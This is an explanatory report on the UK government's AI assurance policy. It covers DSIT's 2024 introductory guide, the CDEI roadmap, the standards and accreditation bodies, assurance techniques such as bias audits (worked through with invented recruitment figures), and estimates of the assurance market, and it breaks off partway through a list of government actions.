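# The UK government's Introduction to AI Assurance and its policy for the AI assurance market

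## What is AI assurance, and why does the UK government promote it?

AI assurance means finding out whether an AI system deserves trust and showing others the result. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for organisations new to the subject, defines it by three steps. Measuring means gathering numerical or descriptive data on how a system works, along with documents on its design and management. Evaluating means judging the system's risks and effects, for instance against a benchmark in a standard or in a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who need them, through a report, a dashboard or, in the longer run, a certificate.

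Suppose an employer buys a ready-made tool to sort job applications. The employer wants to know whether it works, and the applicants want to know whether it treats them fairly, but neither can see how it makes its decisions. Measurement would record which applicants the tool passes and which it rejects. Evaluation would compare that record with an agreed definition of fair selection, and communication would report the result to both in a form they can use.

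The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. A company's directors draw up its accounts, an outside auditor examines them, and investors rely on the auditor's opinion. Accountants divide such an engagement into five elements: three parties (the one responsible, the one who checks and the one who relies on the check), a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. AI fits this scheme unevenly. Accountants have long-settled rules for judging accounts, but the trustworthiness of an AI system includes accuracy, safety, fairness and privacy, and much of this has no agreed criteria. DSIT also uses the term more loosely than accountants do, and counts a firm's tests of its own system as assurance even though no independent party takes part.

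### Justified trust

The government describes the aim of assurance as "justified trust". The idea entered UK policy through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's expert body on data and AI, which published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* in December 2021. Citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures, CDEI distinguished trust, which is people's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that reliance. Trust is justified when it matches the system's trustworthiness. When it doesn't, people may be harmed by relying on a bad system or miss the benefits of a good one by refusing to use it.

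CDEI identifies two obstacles. Organisations struggle to find out reliably whether a system is trustworthy (the information problem), and even when they know, they struggle to tell others in a form those people can use (the communication problem). Of the three steps in DSIT's later definition, measuring and evaluating address the first problem, and communicating addresses the second.

An assessor who finds a system unreliable and tells the buyers has therefore done the job well, even though fewer people will then use the system. This fits a little awkwardly with the government's aim of spreading the use of AI. CDEI recognised part of this problem when it warned that companies may commission checks only on matters that affect their reputation, which it called ethics washing. It also pointed out that long-established checking regimes have failed even when people trusted them. Volkswagen programmed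 its cars to show false emissions figures in official tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless.

### From a research programme to a policy

CDEI, since succeeded by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, began work on assurance in 2020. In a 2021 blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance*, it described a scattered field in which people used the word "audit" for quite different activities. The roadmap followed that December, with the aim of giving the UK a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026.

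The government had several motives for promoting AI assurance, including an openly commercial one. CDEI compared AI assurance with the UK's cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy, and suggested that the new industry could also be worth billions if it grew the same way. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption of similar growth. Assurance was also supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by reassuring hesitant buyers. CDEI cited its own survey, in which over a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Clearer rules would address that worry more directly than an assurance market would, so the survey gives the argument less support than it appears to. The government also wanted to help firms selling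 AI abroad, which need to prove their compliance in terms that foreign buyers and regulators recognise.

The motive that shaped the policy most was probably regulatory. The UK had chosen to govern AI lightly, and in *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) CDEI called the growth of assurance a key component of getting "light-touch" governance right. The government set out that approach in March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It created no general AI law. Instead it named five principles and left existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, to interpret them in their own fields:

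- safety, security and robustness: systems should work securely and safely, and someone should keep assessing the risks;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes;
- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system across its life;
- contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

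DSIT describes these principles as the "what" and assurance, together with technical standards, as the "how". The fairness principle forbids the employer's sorting tool from discriminating unfairly, but it doesn't give the employer a way to check whether the tool does. An assurance technique such as a bias audit provides that check. CDEI had also argued that assurance would benefit regulators, since private assessors could oversee ordinary good practice while regulators saved their limited resources for risky, contentious or novel cases.

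The drawback is that principles without a statute behind them oblige few firms to pay for assurance. Much therefore depends on how firmly each regulator states its expectations, and regulators had still not finished that work three years later. *AI View* (2026), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, included in its early 2026 news a request that UK regulators publish AI guidance.

By February 2024 CDEI had become DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which produced the *Introduction to AI assurance*. In *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024), the unit reported strong support among respondents to the white paper's consultation for using standards and assurance to put the principles into practice. It also promised regular updates to the guide, but as of July 2026 DSIT's publication page listed none, and the guide still used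 GPT-4 as its example of an AI model. The Labour government that took office in 2024 developed the policy further in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

### Who checks the checkers

*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that works on AI practice, argues that even a rigorous evaluation falls short if nobody trusts the evaluator to be competent and impartial. Older industries address this problem with a three-part system, which the UK government wants to extend to AI. Standards bodies write the requirements, assessors check products or organisations against them, and accreditation bodies check the assessors.

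A furniture factory can illustrate the difference between certification and accreditation. The factory wants to convince a retailer that it controls the quality of its work, so it hires a certification body, whose auditors compare its procedures with ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. If the factory passes, it is certified. The retailer may still wonder whether the auditors were competent, so the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses certification bodies and accredits those that pass. A factory that calls itself "accredited to ISO 9001" has therefore confused the two terms. *Accreditation vs Certification*, published by UKAS, says the organisation's task is to "check the checkers". UKAS also runs a free database where the retailer could look up the factory's certificate among more than 300,000 others.

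Accreditation covers only specific activities. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, which cannot assume that its accreditation covers other samples or antigens. AI accreditation is similarly limited. BMTA, a trade association for measurement and testing, reported that UKAS granted BSI its first accreditation for AI certification in January 2026. That accreditation covers certification of the systems organisations use to manage AI, so it would not show a buyer whether BSI can test a particular model for fairness.

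BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the UK's national standards body. It brings together industry, researchers and others to agree on standards, and it represents the country in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It also certifies, as the January accreditation shows, so it has two roles in the chain. UKAS, the sole national accreditation body, is a not-for-profit company funded mainly by fees from those it assesses. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the country's primary measurement standards and works on metrology, the science of measurement. Officials call these three bodies the national quality infrastructure.

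NPL's role is the least obvious, because an AI system has no physical quantity such as length or weight to measure. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains what measurement science can add. A test score describes how a system performed on one set of data. A buyer also needs to know the conditions of the test, how uncertain the result is, and how well it applies to a workplace with different data, routines and levels of human supervision. Metrologists routinely work on such questions, and NPL now has a Centre for AI Measurement, announced in January 2026, to address them for AI.

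Firms can sell certificates without UKAS accreditation. *Accreditation*, the policy page of the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which sponsors UKAS, records established certification bodies' concern about a growing number of unaccredited competitors. Falsely claiming accreditation may be an offence, but selling certificates without claiming it is not, so buyers have to know to ask whether a firm is accredited. UKAS also cannot accredit consultancies that help clients build good practice, which is called "assurance as a service", because it may have to assess those clients' services, and DSIT considers that a conflict of interest. These consultancies are still part of the market that the government wants to grow.

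### "Advice, not assurance"

Assurance depends on agreed standards. DSIT writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", an argument CDEI had made in 2021. Two competent auditors could examine the same recruitment tool and reach opposite verdicts. One might compare the share of men and of women whom the tool passes, while the other looks only at well-qualified candidates and compares how often the tool wrongly rejects each sex. An employer who reads either report is relying on that auditor's judgement about what counts as bias, much as they would rely on a consultant's. If both auditors work to an agreed standard, the report can state whether the tool met it, and somebody else can repeat the check. CDEI wrote that, by this measure, the AI "audits" of 2021 were closer to advisory work, which was useful but depended heavily on the person doing it.

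A single audit may need several kinds of standard. DSIT works through the case of a bias audit:

| Kind of standard | What it settles | Documents DSIT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | What "bias" and "fairness" mean here | IEEE P7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| Process and management | How the organisation should run its affairs | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Measurement | Which methods and metrics to use | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
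| Performance | How much bias is acceptable | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC 12791 |

DSIT lists the same two documents for how much bias is acceptable as for how to measure it. CDEI had already thought universal thresholds unlikely, because people disagree about them and because a level of risk that is tolerable in marketing may be intolerable in medicine. It urged standards bodies to begin with management processes and ways of measuring. With such standards, an auditor can use an agreed method to report the size of the gap between two groups, but must still judge whether the gap is too large, and by DSIT's own maxim that judgement is advice.

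Taken literally, the maxim would rule out one of DSIT's own examples. For an organisation that wants to show it understands the risks of a system it is buying, DSIT suggests an impact assessment measured against a "proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit", neither of which is a consensus standard. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that readers need to trust the assessor less when more of the criteria have been agreed beforehand. CDEI thought that some subjects, such as a system's effects on society, would always need individual judgement, and that a certificate issued where no standard exists could create false confidence. Standards can also mislead, because testing a system against a requirement cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong. CDEI noted that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

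### The AI Standards Hub

The government set up the AI Standards Hub to help British firms find AI standards and have a say in them. The UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* announced it as a pilot led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, with support from BSI and NPL. The Hub offers a searchable database of AI standards, both published and in preparation, along with online courses, events and research. Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (2023) found that nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence standards. The survey measured opinion among people who knew the Hub, so it doesn't show whether the Hub changed any standard.

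The Hub has since turned to larger events, holding its first Global Summit in London in March 2025. Its events list also includes a consultation session on a draft European standard for securing AI systems. The second summit took place in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026, and its partners included the OECD and the UN human rights office. Officials and scientists from Canada, Singapore, the United States and the UK compared their countries' approaches to testing, and other sessions covered healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure. DSIT held its first UK Digital Standards Summit at the same venue straight afterwards.

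Participants in Glasgow repeatedly worried that standards develop too slowly to keep up with AI. The Dutch metrology institute VSL, in *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, contrasted the pace of AI with the slow process of reaching consensus on standards. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust*, reported that companies were already adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while ISO's guidance on them was still at an early planning stage. As one remedy, participants discussed standardising how assessors conduct an evaluation and leaving its content free to change, though this leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

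Pratt also reported a poll from a workshop that Partnership on AI ran with NPL, in which 52% of attendees named low demand for assurance among the biggest gaps. Asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer, ahead of public registers of AI uses and incident reporting at 41%. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on assurance, so the poll is weak evidence of what businesses in general think. Still, the support for legislation contrasts with the UK's approach, which had promoted assurance as part of a system that could do without a general AI law.

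UKAS joined the Hub's partnership in March 2026, which brought in all three bodies of the quality infrastructure. Later that year, the Alan Turing Institute gave up its leading role as it shifted its focus to AI for national resilience, and BSI and NPL took over. DSIT's guide still refers readers to the Hub for its database and training, but in November 2026 the Hub's home page showed only a notice of the change and a statement that it would reopen soon.

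## How do the techniques in the 2024 guidance work, and what can each one show?

The *Introduction to AI assurance* describes six techniques, each with a short example about an unnamed organisation. The definition of a seventh, performance testing, comes from DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a separate online collection of case studies. DSIT recommends qualitative techniques for uncertain matters, such as a system's effects on society, and quantitative ones for things that can be measured objectively, such as a score on a fixed test. It expects organisations to combine several techniques.

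### Risk assessment and impact assessment

A risk assessment is an organised search for what could go wrong. In DSIT's example, an online education company is considering using AI to personalise the videos it shows. Staff raise concerns in workshops, then fill in detailed questionnaires. The company's internal auditors score the risks and write an internal report, which managers use to plan safeguards. A company can do this before it has a system to test, while its plans are still easy to change. However, the result depends on who takes part, and DSIT's example mentions only staff, although learners might notice risks that staff miss. The auditors' scores are also opinions about the system rather than measurements of it.

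An impact assessment considers wider effects, such as those on the environment, equality or human rights. In DSIT's example, a waste collection company plans to manage its sorting with AI. The company adapts a questionnaire from a public toolkit, explains why it wants the system, assesses the likely consequences and publishes a report with the steps it will take to limit harm. Outsiders can later hold the company to that report, but the report contains only predictions. If the company expects to send less recyclable material to landfill, it will have to weigh its waste before and after the change to find out whether it does. In the Portfolio, DSIT calls this later check an impact evaluation, but the introductory guide leaves it out.

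The waste company also edits its own questions, so it could drop the awkward ones. DSIT is unclear about whether an outsider should do the impact assessment. Its summary table lists a UKAS-accredited body as the provider but describes the work as "(self) assessment".

Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires a data protection impact assessment where the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Automated sifting of job applicants would very probably need one. DSIT overstates the duty when it writes that all systems using personal data must have one.

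### Performance testing

Performance testing compares a system's results with numerical targets that the team chose beforehand. DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for employers, suggests testing a model's precision and accuracy with measures that suit the type of model, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Guidance On Responsible Artificial Intelligence In Human Resources*.

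The choice of measure can change how well a tool appears to perform. In an invented example, a tool sifts 800 job applications and passes 192. Experienced recruiters read the same applications and judge 160 people suitable, of whom the tool passed 96. The tool's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that match the recruiters' own, is 80%, from 96 correct passes and 544 correct rejections. But its precision, the share of passed applicants who are suitable, is only 50%, and it missed 64 of the 160 suitable people. Rejecting everyone would also give 80% accuracy, because 640 of the applicants were unsuitable. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 80% accuracy without disclosing the other results.

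The test also treats the recruiters' judgement as correct. If they have undervalued some kinds of candidate, a tool that copies them will still score well.

### The bias audit

A bias audit looks for unfair differences in a system's input data or its results. In DSIT's hypothetical example, a growing company has built an AI tool to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, gets data and access to the tool, and measures which candidates it passes. The auditor finds that the tool favours candidates from a certain area. This may matter legally, because where people live can correlate with their ethnicity, age or disability.

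DSIT gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Of the 800 applicants, 400 come from area A and 400 from area B. The tool passes 30% of those from A and 18% of those from B, a ratio of 0.60. Applicants from one ethnic group number 100 in A and 300 in B, and within each area the tool passes them at the same rate as other applicants.

| | Passed in area A | Passed in area B | Passed overall |
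|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | 30 of 100 | 54 of 300 | 84 of 400 (21%) |
| Other applicants | 90 of 300 | 18 of 100 | 108 of 400 (27%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 400 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |

The group's pass rate is 78% of the other applicants' rate. The group does worse because three-quarters of its applicants live in B, even if the tool never received any data on ethnicity. The auditor can discover this only if the company has recorded applicants' ethnicity or can estimate it.

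The ratio also depends on who applies. If 150 of the group's applicants lived in A and 250 in B, and the other applicants were split 250 in A and 150 in B, the same tool would pass 22.5% of the group and 25.5% of the others, a ratio of 0.88. An audit of one recruitment campaign may therefore not predict the ratio in the next one well.

US employment guidelines dating from 1978 include a rule of thumb for judging whether such a ratio is too low. Federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). The invented tool's ratio of 0.78 is just below this threshold. The rule doesn't apply to the ratio of 0.60 between the areas, because it doesn't cover home addresses.

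The four-fifths rule is only a starting point. The EEOC accepts that a smaller gap can matter, and that a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. In the invented case, if both groups had the same chance of passing, luck would produce a gap at least this wide just under 5% of the time. If every number in the table were halved, the ratio would still be 0.78, but luck would produce such a gap about 16% of the time.

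The rule may also be withdrawn. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the guidelines that contain it, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The American statute on disparate impact would stay in force even if the guidelines were rescinded.

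### What UK law asks instead

The four-fifths rule is not the UK's legal test for indirect discrimination, which section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* defines without a numerical threshold. A court asks whether a "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, at a particular disadvantage, and whether the person complaining is put at that disadvantage. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

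The Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Essop v Home Office* shows how claimants can use statistics in such a case. It concerned a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. According to the judgment, available from The National Archives, the pass rate of minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate. The likelihood of this happening by chance was 0.1%, and nobody knew the reason. The court noted in its summary that claimants commonly use statistics to establish a disadvantage, and that a group can be at a disadvantage even if some of its members pass. The claimants did not have to prove which part of the test was at fault, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office* explains. This should help applicants assessed by an AI tool that nobody can explain, since its pass rates may be enough to make the employer justify it.

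A bias audit can't show whether a difference in pass rates is justified, because pass rates contain no evidence about the job. If the job requires reaching a site quickly in emergencies, an employer may have a good case for preferring people who live nearby. If the tool has only learned that past recruits came from A, it's hard to see what the legitimate aim would be.

Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has also allowed a claim by someone outside the disadvantaged group who suffers substantively the same disadvantage. In the invented case, 100 of B's applicants don't belong to the ethnic group but face the same 18% pass rate. They might have a claim too, but an auditor who reported only the 21% and the 27% would have counted them in the favoured group.

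### Standards without a pass mark

Among the standards DSIT lists for a bias audit, ISO/IEC TR 24027 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 could help the auditor choose a measure, and ISO/IEC 42001 could help the auditor check that somebody at the company is responsible for acting on the result. DSIT sets no pass mark for the audit. It asks "Is some bias acceptable?" and lists TR 24027 beside the question, but TR 24027 is a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs readers and sets no requirements, so a company cannot pass or fail it.

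The auditor's independence is another weak point. In DSIT's example, the auditor agrees the scope with the company and then helps the developers fix the tool after the audit. This is practical, and the auditor probably understands the problem better than anyone, but if the same auditor later checked the repaired tool, they would be judging their own work.

DSIT acknowledged that most bias audits measure only technical or statistical notions of fairness. With Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, it ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge to develop methods that also take account of the social setting and comply with data protection and equality law. For a recruitment tool, this might include asking why the tool rates applicants from B lower, and whether recruiters ever review the applicants it rejects.

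### Compliance audit and conformity assessment

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. In DSIT's example, a British manufacturer that uses AI in production wants to sell a new product abroad. An outside firm reviews its products and processes, and the manufacturer buys a software platform that keeps developers informed of the rules in each market. The manufacturer then has a clearer idea of where it complies. How useful the audit is depends on which rules the auditor checked. A company can fully comply with a weak internal policy. An employer could also handle applicants' data as the UK GDPR requires while its tool for sifting applications discriminated against them, because discrimination falls under the Equality Act.

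Conformity assessment aims to show, through testing, inspection or certification, that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. DSIT is inconsistent about who should do it. It first defines conformity assessment as work by an independent body, then says the need for an independent body depends on the level of risk. The second version is closer to normal usage, in which manufacturers may declare the conformity of some products themselves.

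In DSIT's example, a large technology company hires a UKAS-accredited certification body. The body's written scheme sets the requirements for the products and the method for checking them. The scheme also covers how the company manages production, since a test of one item is little guide to the next unless the company makes them all the same way. If the products pass, the company can show valid certificates to customers and regulators until the certificates' validity ends.

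A certificate covers only what is in the scheme. This is a particular problem with AI, because a developer can change a model soon after it is assessed. DSIT's Portfolio defines conformity assessment as taking place before a product enters the market, but its chart of AI project stages also marks the technique as suitable for live operation. The chart is the better guide for software that changes after sale. Buyers also need to check what kind of certificate a supplier has. DSIT suggests certification against ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that want to demonstrate good governance. An employer with that certificate ought to have a procedure for finding a gap like the one between 21% and 27%, but the certificate doesn't show that there is no such gap.

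### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system meets a requirement. In DSIT's example, a bank hires consultants to verify an updated model that helps to assess mortgage applications. DSIT doesn't say which requirements they check. A plausible one is that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. The consultants would write this as a precise condition, then try to prove that it holds for every possible application or find one that breaks it. If the model adds up points, they only need to show that the points for income never fall as income rises. Verifying a neural network requires specialised software, which may not be able to handle a large network.

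A successful proof is stronger evidence than a performance test, because a test can only try a sample of cases. But the proof covers only the properties that somebody specified. The bank's model could satisfy the income condition and still refuse one ethnic group more often or misjudge who will repay. It would also treat a false income figure as true. DSIT therefore overstates what the process can do when it says that it "ensures that any potential risks or errors are identified" before the bank uses the system. The consultants can identify only violations of the requirements on their list, and nobody knows how to express a requirement such as "lends responsibly" as a formula.

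### Matching effort to risk

DSIT recommends a proportionate approach, with a few techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones. It doesn't define either risk level or say which techniques to use for each. An organisation therefore has to rate its own risk, and it saves money if it rates the risk too low.

DSIT gave employers more specific advice six weeks later in *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, to which the data protection and equality regulators contributed. The guidance arranges the checks by stage, from before an employer buys a tool until it is in live use, and recommends repeating many of them, including bias audits and performance tests. Repeating them partly addresses the problem of changing applicant pools. The guidance was still current policy two years later. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, pointed to it when asked how the government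 prevents algorithmic bias (Parallel Parliament, *Recruitment*, 2026).

The introductory guide closes with five actions for organisations:

- consider existing regulation, such as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act;
- build up staff skills, for instance with the Alan Turing Institute's workbooks;
- review internal governance and risk management, so that staff can raise problems quickly and someone with authority can decide what to do;
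- look out for new guidance from regulators;
- consider taking part in the development of AI standards, where small firms are underrepresented.

None of the five actions is to carry out an assurance technique, so a company could complete all of them without examining any of its AI systems.

The guide is a clear introduction, and a manager could learn from it in an hour what kinds of check exist and which one to ask a supplier about. The manager could not use it to run a bias audit, because DSIT doesn't explain which groups to compare or how many applicants the comparison needs. The six examples are also rather optimistic, as none shows an organisation delaying or abandoning its system because of what it found. The guide is voluntary, so the firms with most to hide can ignore it, although the laws it mentions still apply to them.

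For more detail, DSIT refers readers to the Portfolio, which it announced in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *From principles to practice* (2023). The Portfolio began with fourteen case studies, according to Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. The GOV.UK documentation page *Document type* lists 75. Organisations describe their own methods, and DSIT warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. Some descriptions include weaknesses in the method. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, for example, says that its method relies on suppliers who may be reluctant to tell the government customer everything relevant about a system.

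### General-purpose models and agents

Most examples in the guide, which DSIT had not revised by July 2026, describe organisations using AI for a particular job, such as sorting waste or sifting candidates. The guide's techniques are harder to apply to general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. A developer can't carry out a full impact assessment of such a model because it doesn't know everything customers will do with it. DSIT's distinction between a model and the system built around it helps, because a law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts can assess that use even if it can't assess the model.

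Bias audits need more adaptation, because a chatbot produces text rather than the countable results an auditor gets from a sifting tool. One solution is to send pairs of requests that differ only in a person's name or sex and compare the answers. The guide refers readers to the Portfolio, which is more up to date and now includes an audit by the company Resaro of testimonials written by language models, and a chatbot bias assessment by another company, FairNow.

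The guide offers no advice on AI agents, which raise a further difficulty for testers because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account may reach the same goal by different steps each time, so testers have to examine the steps as well as the outcome, preferably in a copy of the company's systems where mistakes do no damage. Formal verification could help here. Engineers may be able to prove that the ordinary software around a large language model never releases a payment above £500 without a person's approval, although nobody can prove that the model itself will always behave well.

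## How large is the UK market, and why was a tool meant to raise demand dropped?

When DSIT published its introductory guide in February 2024, it had no full estimate of how many firms in the UK offered AI assurance or how much businesses wanted it. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which DSIT published that November, combined research on both questions. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. DG Cities, another consultancy, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 more who worked in self-driving vehicles, financial services or recruitment. The research firm Thinks ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023) records a £159,725 contract with Frontier that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, so the market figures probably describe that winter.

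### Who counts as a supplier

Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people on this work and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. It is smaller than sales, so *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, is wrong to call the £1 billion "revenues".

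| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialist assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters, which use AI themselves | 33 | 6% |

The largest group is companies that develop AI. DSIT doesn't separate the assurance they sell to others from the tests they run on their own products, and its broad definition of assurance covers both. The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion GVA. Specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce. If the other two groups' share of GVA is similar to their 4% share of staff, developers account for roughly £0.6 billion, or three-fifths of the total. On that estimate, an employer who wants an independent firm to check a recruitment tool is choosing from less than half of the reported market. People in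 the focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make, so much of the market would not meet their standard.

DSIT compares its 84 specialists with the 17 that a government study of the AI sector had found in 2023, and concludes that this part of the market grew significantly in two years. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, because the earlier study covered the whole AI industry. DSIT's 2025 roadmap also cites the same research for an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which may mean that most of the 524 are based mainly abroad. DSIT says that the UK market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

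### Two forecasts for 2035

The best-known figure in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* is its forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Reaching that from £1.01 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 18.5% a year. The forecast mainly assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, which Frontier thinks could happen even if many of the present barriers remain.

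DSIT repeats that assumption in the body of its report, but in the foreword the Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, writes that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken". The two statements are compatible if the market can reach £6.53 billion by itself and needs help only to go further. The trade association techUK (2024) blurred this distinction when it told its members that the market could grow to over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed". On Frontier's reasoning, the market would reach about £6.53 billion without a new policy, so the government could not count that figure as a benefit of the policy, and reaching it in 2035 would not prove that the policy had worked.

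Five years of growth is weak evidence for an eleven-year forecast, especially in a young market where a few new firms can produce a high growth rate. The forecast could also be too low. Businesses need AI assurance only because they use AI, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the GVA of the whole UK AI sector at £3.7 billion in 2022 and £11.8 billion in 2024, a rise of about 79% a year. If assurance grew at even a fraction of that rate, it would pass £6.53 billion well before 2035. But the assurance market may not follow the AI sector, because businesses can adopt AI without paying anyone to check it.

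By September 2025 the official forecast had nearly tripled. In the foreword to the roadmap, the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That would require growth of about 30.5% a year and make assurance alone larger than the entire AI sector was in 2024. DSIT gives no source or method for the figure. It still uses the old totals of 524 firms and £1.01 billion, so the increase doesn't come from a new count of the market. The condition has also changed, from removing barriers to buying assurance to removing barriers to using AI. Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* forecasts a similar amount by 2030, but the roadmap doesn't connect the two estimates. The £18.8 billion appears to be the latest official forecast, but it's hard to give it much weight until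 DSIT explains it.

### Why businesses don't buy more

Frontier also estimated that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers currently earn. The range is so wide that it shows little more than that potential spending exceeds current revenue. The survey is more useful for explaining why the gap exists.

*AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports that nearly all the business leaders knew of risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessment (61%). Only 37% knew of model cards, which are short documents describing a model's uses and limits, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Businesses were using the best-known techniques long before AI, so the leaders who knew of risk assessment may never have assessed the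 risks of an AI system.

The term "AI assurance" is also a problem. When asked which term they preferred for the work of making sure that AI functions as intended, 30% of respondents chose "AI governance" and 10% chose "AI assurance". One interviewee from a bank called the government's term "too woolly". Terms also differ between countries. Official American guidance uses the term "AI risk management", and 31% of respondents named the lack of international standard terms as a barrier to understanding. This makes it harder for a British firm selling abroad to explain to customers what a check covered.

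DSIT found that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports a hopeful view from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, that fear of bad publicity and the wish to win customers' trust may lead companies to adopt assurance voluntarily. These motives probably work best for failures that the public would notice. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns how the employer's tool treated everyone else. The focus groups suggest that customers won't put much pressure on companies either, as people relied on familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and wanted detailed information only about high-risk uses.

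### What legal uncertainty does to demand

Only 44% of the leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with UK regulations. The reasons they cited included a lack of understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), a limited understanding of assurance techniques (50%) and a limited understanding of assurance in general (48%). Leaders in medicine and manufacturing were more comfortable than those in media and marketing, and Houghton and King suggest that heavy regulation of medicine may partly explain this.

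Uncertainty about the law can raise or lower demand for assurance. A company that doesn't understand its duties may hire an adviser to explain them, but it has less reason to pay for a formal check while the criteria may still change. In 2024 the government was adding to the uncertainty, because it had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems while leaving everyone else to the existing regulators. Frontier found that firms were unsure how UK rules would apply in future and how they would fit with foreign ones such as the EU AI Act.

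Firm legal duties seem to create demand for AI assurance even in other countries. DSIT cites research for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, in which more British users of assurance were looking to the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they chose services. The forum attributes the market's growth to the wider use of AI and the need to meet standards of good governance. According to the Social Market Foundation, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards in the paper behind the foundation's market forecast. DSIT chose to inform buyers instead of adopting such a plan.

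### Four promises

Frontier Economics attributed the market's weakness to four kinds of market failure. Buyers and sellers lack information about each other's products. Assurance benefits people who don't pay for it, such as job applicants, so firms buy less than would be best for society. Nobody knows how the AI market will develop. The parties also fail to coordinate, for instance on common standards. Frontier Economics named five areas for policy: raising awareness, giving firms incentives to use assurance, accrediting products and professionals, supporting research, and encouraging consortia.

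DSIT responded with four actions:

- an AI Assurance Platform, a "one-stop-shop" website with guidance and new tools for small firms;
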